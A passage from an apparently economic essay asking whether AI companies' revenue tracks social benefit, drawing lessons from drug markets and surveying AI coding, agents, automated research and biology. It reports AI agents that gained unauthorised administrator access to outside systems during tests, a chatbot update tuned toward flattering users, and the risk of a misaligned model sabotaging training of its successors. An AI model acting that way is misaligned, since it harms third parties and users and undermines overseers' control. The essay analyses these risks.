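Rare but severe harms are harder to see in averages. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people were already unwell or whether ChatGPT made them worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued. A trial with a few thousand people would probably miss harm this rare, and so would a measure of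 how much the typical user values the product.

### What advertising changes

Subscriptions and advertising give a company different incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 200 messages leaves the company with $18. If flattery doubles the number of messages, the company keeps only $16. If a user instead pays nothing but brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue per message, the company keeps $2 from 200 messages and $4 from 400, so it gains from every extra message.

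Subscriptions therefore give a company less reason to waste users' time, but the company still profits from keeping them subscribed. If flattery persuades the subscriber to stay for one more month, the company gains far more than the $2 it spent on extra messages. HH also came about ten months before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, so the problem doesn't require advertising.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly since it started in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that annualised advertising revenue had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $1 billion in August and $2 billion just before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached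 $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that pace will last. Even $3 billion is about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. The incentive is still weaker than that of a social network funded by advertising, but it is growing.

Chatbot advertising may also work more like search advertising than advertising on TikTok. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. If advertisers pay mainly to reach people who are about to buy something, OpenAI earns little from a long conversation about loneliness and has more reason to interfere with shopping advice than to keep people talking.

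OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects advertisements uses the conversation to find relevant products, but runs separately from the one that writes replies. This separation should make it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer. It doesn't prevent OpenAI from training ChatGPT to be more habit-forming, which could raise advertising revenue even if the two systems shared nothing.

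The company addressed this risk when it announced the advertisements in January 2026, saying that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That promise is useful, but outsiders can't easily check it. The company could also keep it while pursuing a target for daily users, like the one from October 2025.

### Whether adults should be left to choose

Many people would answer all of this with the argument that adults may decide for themselves. OpenAI's staff debated this as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology and some users had fallen in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought supplying Replika was too risky. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In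 October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

People's right to choose is a good reason not to ban AI companions or flattering chatbots, but it doesn't make their choices good evidence of benefit. People also have a right to buy dietary supplements that don't work, and we can learn little about their health from how much they spend on them.

The argument from choice is weakest against the product market trap, because recognizing the trap doesn't require an outsider to overrule people's judgment of what is good for them. The students themselves valued TikTok's absence, but none of them could individually choose a campus without it, so each did the best they could with the options they had. Someone who cares about people getting what they want should care about this trap too.

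With flattery, the critic does have to claim that some users are mistaken, and needs better evidence. A choice probably deserves more weight the sooner the user finds out whether it was a good one. A programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, and a firm that pays for a coding tool every month has had many chances to cancel. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never learn what better advice would have led to. Most of the revenue in frontier AI comes from businesses, so for most of that revenue, payment is better evidence that the buyer benefits than the experiments on personal advice might suggest.

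### Measurements that would help

Researchers could test whether AI is a trap by repeating the TikTok experiment with chatbots. They would ask students or employees how much they would have to be paid to give up AI while others kept using it, and how much they would have to be paid, or would pay, for everyone at their school or firm to give it up together. They would need to ask about each use separately, because people might pay to have everyone stop using AI for homework but want a large sum to have everyone stop using it for coding.

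Researchers could check whether people misjudge AI's value to them by asking how much they would want to be paid to give it up, both before and after a few weeks without it. Someone who wanted $40 a week beforehand but only $10 after two weeks away had probably overestimated the benefit. Someone who wanted more after the break had been underestimating how much AI helped them. Zhao and colleagues' trial already has the right structure for this test.

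Neither study would show whether the chatbot version that earns the most also helps people most. Developers could find out with the A/B tests they already run. For each update, a company could follow a random sample of users for several months and ask whether ChatGPT or Claude had helped with what they wanted, how their relationships were going and whether they regretted taking any of its advice. After a few dozen updates, the company could check whether the versions that brought more users back each day or earned more revenue also did better on these measures.

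This would not require many people. Detecting a difference as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found in loneliness takes about 1,600 users for each version, and ChatGPT has more than a billion a week. It would be harder to get a company to publish the results if they showed that its most profitable version was worse for users.

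## What drug markets show about profit and benefit

In the United States, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until long clinical trials have satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Yet drug companies neglect some of the most valuable medicines, and at least one bestseller that passed the FDA's review probably did much more harm than good. This suggests that buyers' inability to tell what works isn't the only reason profit can be a poor guide to benefit.

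### Selling before people fall ill or after

A vaccine and a cure for the same disease could spare people the same amount of suffering, but the cure can earn more. Kremer and Snyder's *Preventives Versus Treatments* attributes this to when people buy each one. People buy a vaccine before they know whether they will fall ill, and some face a much higher risk than others. They buy a cure once they have the disease, when their earlier risk no longer matters.

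Kremer and Snyder's example has 100 people and a disease that does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. A vaccine and a cure both work perfectly and cost nothing to make. One company sells them, and it can't charge people according to their risk. If everyone has a 19 per cent chance of catching the disease, each person will pay $19 for the vaccine, so the company earns $1,900. It would earn the same from a cure by charging $100 to the 19 people who fall ill.

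Now suppose that 90 of the people have a 10 per cent risk and the other 10 are certain to catch the disease. On average, 19 people still fall ill.

| | Price | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | $100 | The 19 who fall ill | $1,900 |
| Vaccine at a high price | $100 | The 10 at high risk | $1,000 |
| Vaccine at a low price | $10 | All 100 | $1,000 |

If research costs just under $1,900 for the cure and just over $1,000 for the vaccine, the company will develop the cure. The vaccine would give society the same health benefit for almost $900 less. If research on the cure costs slightly more than $1,900, the company will develop neither, and society again loses almost $900.

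The gap can grow without limit as the disease gets rarer. Adding 900 people with a 1 per cent risk raises revenue from the cure to $2,800, and then adding another 9,000 people with a 0.1 per cent risk raises it to $3,700. The company can still earn at most $1,000 from the vaccine, whichever group it sets the price for.

HIV is fairly close to this pattern because a small number of people have many sexual partners and most have few. Kremer and Snyder calculate that an HIV vaccine in the United States would earn 26 per cent as much as a treatment, or 38 per cent once they allow for the link between risk and income. For human papillomavirus, which is far more common, a vaccine and a treatment would earn much more similar amounts.

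They also compared diseases, and found that a vaccine was up to 40 percentage points less likely to exist for diseases whose risk was concentrated in this way. They found no such gap for drugs. If these diseases were simply harder to research, there should have been fewer drugs for them too, although something about them might make vaccines in particular difficult to develop.

The bias can also favour prevention. Suppose everyone has the same 19 per cent risk, but one patient in ten would suffer $550 of harm and the rest only $50. The average harm is still $100, so the vaccine still earns $1,900. The cure now earns at most $1,045, because most patients would pay far less for it than the worst-affected would. The bias depends on how much buyers differ at the moment of sale, in ways the seller can't charge for.

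*Preventives Versus Treatments Redux* (Kremer and Snyder, 2018) later applied the theory to worldwide demand for HIV drugs and put the potential loss at 62 per cent of the global gain from curing HIV. Society would lose this much only if research costs distorted the company's choice as badly as possible, so the figure is not an estimate of losses so far.

In the same calculation, a company with a monopoly would set the price of an HIV drug so high that only 4 per cent of infected people would buy it. This matches actual prices and sales in the early 2000s, before subsidies in poorer countries grew. Acemoglu estimated that markets neglect prevention, based on the higher margins on treatment. The theory also offers one possible reason for those margins.

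### Slow trials and short patents

Companies also have reasons to favour medicines they can test quickly. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this in cancer, where trials take longer when patients live longer, because researchers usually can't show that a drug extends life until enough patients have died.

They give two prostate cancer trials as examples. A private company paid for a trial of a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread through the body and which about 20 per cent of patients survive for five years. That trial took 3 years. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for a trial of a treatment for localised cancer, which about 80 per cent of patients survive for five years. That trial took 18 years.

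A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of application, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a drug, long before they can sell it. If both trials had begun on the day of the application, the treatment with the shorter trial would have had 17 years of protected sales, and the other would have had 2. A 1984 law lets companies extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials, which would raise the 2 years to 7.

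Impatience widens the gap between profit and benefit. Suppose each treatment earns the same amount every year until its patent expires, but provides the same benefit to patients every year forever.

| Who is valuing the treatments | Value of the slower treatment, compared with the faster one |
|---|---|
| Society, discounting the future at 5% a year | About a half |
| A company that also discounts at 5% | About a quarter |
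| A company that discounts at 10% | About a seventh |

Society has good reason to prefer the faster treatment, since patients get it 15 years sooner. But patent rules cut the slower treatment's value relative to the faster one from a half to a quarter, and the company's impatience cuts it further to a seventh. Budish and colleagues describe both effects but could not tell from their data which matters more.

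Their data came from a registry of cancer trials between 1973 and 2011, which they matched to records of how long patients survived. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, and just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. A group with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher than another's typically had about 9 per cent fewer trials.

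This might only mean that late-stage cancers are easier to research or that their patients want drugs more. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations using blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for survival. In leukaemia, for example, researchers can count blood cells instead of waiting for deaths. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Where patients die so quickly that the surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which would be surprising if blood cancers were simply easier to research.

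Anyone acting for society would also favour quick projects to some extent, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. A 10-percentage-point rise in survival rates was associated with about 9 per cent fewer public trials and 13 per cent fewer private ones. Public funders may have been filling gaps that companies left, so the difference is good evidence of a private bias towards quick projects but a poor measure of its size. All six cancer prevention drugs that the FDA had then approved relied on surrogate endpoints or on mainly public funding.

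To estimate how much long trials harm patients, Budish and colleagues asked how other cancers would have fared if their survival rates had improved as much between 1973 and 2003 as those of comparable blood cancers. Five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, this comes to about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each.

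The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. The estimate also includes the benefit of getting drugs to patients sooner, which shorter trials would bring even if companies had no bias, so only part of the 890,000 life-years is due to companies' incentives.

### A bestseller that killed people

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in January 1996. Sales rose from $48 million that year to $3.1 billion in 2010. The FDA had approved the drug, and its original label stated that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely. But anyone who crushed the pill could get 12 hours' worth of the drug at once.

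It is hard to know how many deaths OxyContin caused, because doctors were becoming more willing to prescribe opioids in general and other companies sold them too. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* by comparing states. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state monitoring agency. Before the launch, Purdue's market researchers found that doctors in such states had little interest in the drug, and recommended promoting it only in other states. By 2000, states without the forms were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as states with them.

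Before 1996, overdose deaths followed similar trends in the two groups of states and were somewhat more common in the five with triplicate forms. Soon after the launch, they began to rise much faster in the other states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if those states had also had the forms in 1996, they would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths and 45 per cent fewer opioid overdose deaths up to 2017.

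Five states is a small group, and they might have differed in some other way. But several checks support the result:

- Indiana and Michigan had abolished their triplicate forms in 1994, and their overdose deaths rose much as they did in states that had never had them.
- Both groups of states received almost the same amount of hydrocodone, an opioid that the forms mostly did not cover.
- Deaths from causes such as suicide and alcohol did not show the same pattern.

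All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet the gap in deaths lasted. Alpert and colleagues think this is because Purdue kept sending its sales staff to the doctors who already prescribed the most. After the company made the pill harder to abuse in 2010, users switched to illegal drugs, and large differences appeared between the states in deaths from heroin and fentanyl.

A lawyer for Purdue blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied the drugs illegally. Courts may need to divide the blame, but a death reduces social benefit no matter who was at fault.

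The study did not measure how much pain OxyContin relieved, so it can't show on its own whether the drug did net harm. But if a life is worth $10 million, the figure US policymakers use, the loss from 310 deaths a year would equal the drug's total sales in 2010. Even if the pain relief was worth ten times what people paid for it, 3,100 deaths a year would cancel it out. Opioid overdoses killed almost 500,000 Americans in about two decades from 1999, an average of more than 20,000 a year, and the comparison between states suggests that OxyContin's launch explains a substantial share. The drug therefore probably did more harm than good.

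The FDA's approval did not prevent this harm. Trials mainly test what happens to patients who take a drug as directed, while much of the harm came from misuse. Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines in 2007 and agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement in 2020. At $10 million a life, the two amounts together equal about 890 deaths.

### Antibiotics that nobody should use yet

New antibiotics have the opposite problem. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic as people use it, so doctors keep the newest ones for infections that nothing else can treat. A hospital benefits from having one available even in a month when no patient needs it, but a company that charges by the packet earns nothing that month. If the company promoted the drug as hard as Purdue promoted OxyContin, sales would rise and the drug would stop working sooner.

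Last-resort antibiotics sell too little to cover the cost of developing them, according to a campaign network's statement in the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). The network wants more public money for antibiotics, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But NHS England, which has to pay for the drugs, also says in its *Antimicrobial products subscription model guidance on commercial arrangements* that holding new antibiotics back until patients need them is not viable for the companies that make them.

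The need for new antibiotics is large. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) estimates that resistance contributes to 35,200 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. Yet scientists have not discovered a new class of antibiotic since the 1980s, according to NHS England's *The Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model*. Poor sales are probably only part of the reason, since the science may also have become harder.

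The UK's solution is a subscription, in which the health service pays a company a fixed annual fee based mainly on the antibiotic's value to patients and not on how much of it doctors use. Suppose a course of a new antibiotic costs £1,000 and doctors prescribe 500 courses a year. Ordinary sales would bring in £500,000. A subscription of £10 million a year would pay 20 times as much, and the company would gain nothing by encouraging doctors to prescribe more.

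The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) reports that each contract will be worth between £5 million and £20 million a year, so the £100 million annual budget could cover between 5 and 20 antibiotics. If these drugs prevented even 1 per cent of the deaths linked to resistance, each death prevented would cost about £284,000.

The UK tested subscriptions in a pilot, the first of its kind in the world. NHS England planned for contracts under the full scheme to start in April 2026, but they will now start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). It is therefore too early to know whether subscriptions will lead companies to develop antibiotics they would otherwise have abandoned.

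In November 2026 the European Union adopted a voluntary subscription scheme of its own. It will also give companies that develop priority antibiotics vouchers that delay competition for another of their medicines. Governments don't have to pay a fee for the vouchers, but patients and insurers will presumably pay more for the other medicine.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nobody has run these studies on AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference that depends on whether the cause of each problem in drug markets is also present in AI markets.

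Kremer and Snyder's theory applies to any product whose buyers differ in ways the seller can't reflect in the price. Computer security is a plausible example. A company that sells protection against hackers has customers with very different risks, while a company that cleans up after attacks sells to customers who know they have a problem. Cleanup could therefore be more profitable even when protection would do more good.

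But losses from an attack also vary widely, which reduces what the clean-up company can earn, just as varied symptoms reduced earnings from the cure. A software company can also charge a bank more than a bakery. The bias against prevention may therefore be weak in computer security, or even reversed. It can't explain neglect of the worst AI risks, because nobody could sell a cure after an irreversible disaster. Preventing such a disaster earns too little mainly because most of the people protected are not customers.

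The preference for quick results probably carries over to AI better. Patents seem to matter much less in AI than in medicine, but AI developers have even less time than drug companies to profit from their work, because rivals usually overtake a new model within months. A developer can learn within minutes whether a model's code works, but would need years to learn whether an AI tutor leaves children better educated. Developers therefore have a reason to put too much effort into abilities they can test quickly.

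However, an AI company can sell the tutor today and never run a trial, whereas a drug company earns nothing until its trial ends. Developers will therefore probably tune many AI tutors to something they can measure sooner, such as how often children come back.

Measures such as whether users return daily are AI's surrogate endpoints, and they help only if they predict the benefit people care about. Doctors had good reason to believe that blood counts in leukaemia predict survival. OpenAI had much less reason to believe that daily return predicted benefit, but it chose the flattering HH update partly because of that measure.

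Finding a good surrogate can take decades. The evidence that blood pressure and cholesterol predict heart disease came largely from the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded. Budish and colleagues point out that a single company has little reason to pay for such work, because most of the benefit goes to other companies. For the same reason, a single AI company probably has little incentive to find out which early signs show that a chatbot will help someone in the long run.

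Unlike drug companies, developers of general-purpose AI models do not have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe and effective before selling them. Profit could therefore be a less reliable guide to social benefit in AI, since no regulator screens out products that don't work. But the FDA's demand for evidence also makes cancer trials long, and AI companies do not face that delay.

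Prescription drugs and AI products also differ in who pays. With OxyContin, a doctor chose the drug, a patient took it and an insurer often paid, so nobody compared the whole cost with the whole benefit. A firm that buys a coding assistant usually pays for it and sees the results, so this kind of failure is less likely. A free chatbot funded by advertisers, or software that an employer chooses and its staff have to use, would be closer to the OxyContin case.

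Insurers can also make prevention more profitable. In Kremer and Snyder's example, an insurer that covered all 100 people could pay up to $1,900 for the vaccine, because it would otherwise have to buy 19 cures at $100 each. Kremer and Snyder find that such buyers reduce the bias but don't remove it if they negotiate the price after the company has paid for its research. Few buyers of AI cover everyone at risk, so AI products that prevent harm may be harder to sell than vaccines.

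Medicines are also much easier to judge one at a time than uses of an AI model. Alpert and colleagues could track a single drug, with its own sales figures, from state to state. An AI company sells the same model for thousands of uses, often under one subscription, and a very harmful use might bring in too little money to show up in its accounts.

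## Which AI capabilities sell well and leave risks unpaid

AI companies mostly charge businesses by how much they use a model, whatever they use it for. Usage-based sales supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. A customer who asks Claude to repair a payroll program pays the same rate as one who asks it to look for a way to break into someone else's. Anyone estimating what each capability earns has to combine product sales, surveys and outside estimates.

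The evidence about harm is just as uneven. Measured harms have already happened and been counted. Plausible risks are those where the cause is already at work or something similar has happened, but nobody knows how large the damage will be. Conjectural harms have never happened, and people expect them only on theoretical grounds. The largest possible losses from AI are nearly all conjectural, so they should be considered separately but still included.

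### What businesses buy

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). None of it came from advertising. The company also made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

Much of this growth came from programming. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, and two companies received 70 per cent of it, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from about $2.5 billion in February to about $15.1 billion in August. The August figure is an estimate by the data firm TickerTrends, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

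That would be a little under a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Coding's share is probably higher, because other companies build coding tools on Anthropic's models. Office workers spend much less. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Claude's enterprise plan who doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

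Anthropic's best model sells less well than a cheaper one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduces billing data from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. In July, Ramp's customers spent 28 per cent of their Anthropic budget on Opus 4.8 and only 8 per cent on the more expensive Fable 5. Most businesses seem to want competent work at a reasonable price and have little use for the most advanced abilities.

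The most serious risks mostly come from capabilities that also sell well. Dangerous abilities are hard to remove without losing revenue because they depend on the same skills customers pay for. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can usually also work out how to break into it, so developers who compete to sell better coding tools also produce better hacking tools.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

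More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the number to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

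The flaws AI finds were already in the software, so a record number of discoveries doesn't mean that software is getting worse. When Microsoft fixes one, everybody who runs the program is safer, and hardly any of them have paid an AI developer for it. This is an external benefit of coding ability. We can count the flaws fixed, but we don't know how many attacks the fixes prevented.

Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has probably doubled along with the number recorded. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. AI may not be responsible for all of the increase, and a flaw counts once however many computers attackers use it against.

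Extra data breaches would make coding tools harmful overall if they cost more than buyers and sellers gain from the tools. Choi cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a breach. If the gains came to only $34 billion, the amount businesses spent on the tools, it would take about 7,000 extra breaches a year at that cost to offset those gains. If there were 700 more exploited flaws, each would have to cause about ten such breaches.

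AI coding tools could cause widespread harm, because one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies. But buyers may gain several times what they pay, and better defences offset some of the damage. The tools have therefore probably done more good than harm so far, though the margin is less certain than their sales suggest.

The gap between finding and fixing flaws is easiest to see in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude to search important software for them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a November 2026 review of Anthropic's public ledger, in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On these numbers, only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws have a confirmed fix, although some maintainers may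 have made repairs that the ledger did not yet show.

Until someone fixes a flaw that an AI model has found, an attacker with a similar model could find it too. The people who have to fix these flaws are often volunteers, who aren't paid for the growing backlog of work AI has created.

Paying for the fixes might be cheap. If each of the 4,866 flaws takes four hours to fix at $100 an hour, which is a guess, the bill would be about $1.9 million. Anthropic took in that much roughly every 15 minutes during the third quarter. Even at 40 hours per flaw, the bill would equal about two and a half hours of revenue. Money wouldn't solve the whole problem, since few people know some of these programs well enough to change them safely. But the cost doesn't look large enough to explain the backlog by itself, and a more likely explanation is that nobody who profits from the model has to pay it.

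Anthropic has given up some sales to reduce this risk. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at breaking into software. About 50 Glasswing partners used it instead, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic has kept later models back too. Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

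We can only guess how much revenue Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos Preview. If the model had earned the same 8 per cent share of revenue that Fable 5 took among Ramp's customers, Anthropic would have received about $900 million from it in the second quarter. The true loss was probably smaller, because many buyers would have switched from other Claude models. Holding the model back also hurt organisations outside the programme, such as hospitals and small software firms, which couldn't use it to check their own systems.

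Criminals and spies also use the cheaper models. Choi recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had Claude Code carry out major stages of their break-ins. The developer earns revenue from such attackers as it does from other customers, while the victims bear the losses.

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue comes from customers who broke its rules. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion that EconoTimes reports for the first nine months of 2026 in *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). This isn't a measure of income from crime. Fried notes that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, which mostly hurts Anthropic because a rival sends Claude a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

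### Agents that got out of their tests

An agent that finishes a job is worth more to most businesses than a chatbot that explains how to do it. Claude Code is one such agent, but its sales are already counted in the coding figures. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026, and says in its prospectus that customers adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Fast adoption is evidence of demand, but Anthropic's sales figures don't show how much customers gain from agents in particular.

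*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed some settings and opened a person's private information. OpenAI has disclosed a similar incident, which Willison calls an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

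Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That is reassuring about the models' goals, but it also means that a model can break into a stranger's computer simply through persistent work on a legitimate task.

These intrusions are measured harm, though the extent of the victims' losses is unclear. They happened in tests, so no customer paid for them, but they came from the same persistence that customers pay for. A firm with old and badly documented software wants an agent that keeps trying when the first approach fails. The firm benefits from the persistence, while part of the extra risk falls on the owners of any other system the agent can reach.

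More incidents are plausible because companies often can't control what their agents do. In surveys that Choi cites, 79 per cent of organisations said that agents created access routes they found hard to monitor, and only 22 per cent applied their access rules consistently. Among organisations that had reported an AI-related security incident, 97 per cent lacked proper AI access controls.

It is uncertain who would pay if an agent did $10 million of damage to a company that had never dealt with Anthropic. Franzen reports that Anthropic itself says it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it and whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. Either Anthropic or the organisation using the agent could probably afford damage of this size, so the law could make one of them pay for the risk.

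A catastrophe is different. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In the earlier example of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, a company of that size would stand to lose its whole value, which equals 15 per cent of the damage. The victims would receive far less, because the shares would lose most of their value as soon as the disaster happened. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June would have covered 1.3 per cent of the damage.

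Insurance wouldn't fully cover these risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Although an agent causing harm on that scale is still conjecture, insurers' inability to pay for it is already a fact.

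### AI that speeds up AI research

The most valuable use of a model may be one its developer never sells. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) distinguish four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. They expect businesses and governments to be fairly cautious buyers. Internal use worries them more, because outsiders can't easily see what a company does with its own models. Internal use also has no customer who could refuse to buy.

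A developer that uses AI to improve its next model can get ahead of its rivals, and even a short lead is worth a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by late August its annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew by 20.8 per cent in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 5.2 per cent for Claude Code.

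If the whole increase came from having a better model, each week of delay would have cost OpenAI about $200 million in revenue. Over twelve weeks, the time a typical frontier model takes to lose half its share of revenue, the loss would have been about $2.4 billion. These figures are too high, because price cuts and general growth in demand must explain some of the rise, but they give an idea of how expensive a few more weeks of safety testing can look from inside the company.

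Society would lose much less from the same delay. If a rival were about to release a model nearly as good, most of the $200 million would go to the rival, and customers would miss only a week of a slightly better product. A developer therefore has too much reason to hurry whenever several companies have models of similar quality. The argument is weaker for a company far ahead of its rivals, because its customers would have nothing comparable to use in the meantime.

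Companies disagree about how much AI already speeds up this research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, as Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

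OpenAI's data suggest that progress in pretraining is accelerating. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published several years of results for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual relationship between loss and computing power implies that progress should have slowed.

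Something besides a routine increase in computing power probably helped OpenAI. It could have been AI systems doing research, but better ideas from human researchers or better training data would produce the same curve. The text in the test was also OpenAI's own code, and a model can improve faster on code than on other things. DeepMind's October report relied on an internal index of capability that might miss a recent change. AI has quite possibly sped up research at one company and not yet at the other.

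Automated AI research has caused no measured harm, but Nolan's account of the prospectus includes a plausible risk. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic also expects that its models' alignment may become harder to measure.

The idea that such faults would end in people losing control of AI altogether is conjecture, but some of the people selling the technology take it seriously. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even the lower figure is about twice the 4.9 per cent risk that would be acceptable in Jones's model in return for 10 per cent growth when well-being has a ceiling. The whole range would be acceptable in the version where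 AI also doubles life expectancy. Amodei's numbers are a personal judgement about AI as a whole, and nobody has a good way to check them.

### Help with biology

AI that understands biology could help researchers develop medicines, but also help somebody make a weapon. The revenue from this capability is hard to find, because Anthropic's prospectus divides the company's products into a platform for developers, a coding agent and an agent for office work. Drug companies and laboratories appear in the accounts only as customers of those products.

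The best evidence about misuse comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole set, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference of one person.

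Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

The result counts against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn an ordinary person into a capable biologist. It is weaker evidence about the much better models of December 2026, or about people with laboratory training who need help with one difficult step.

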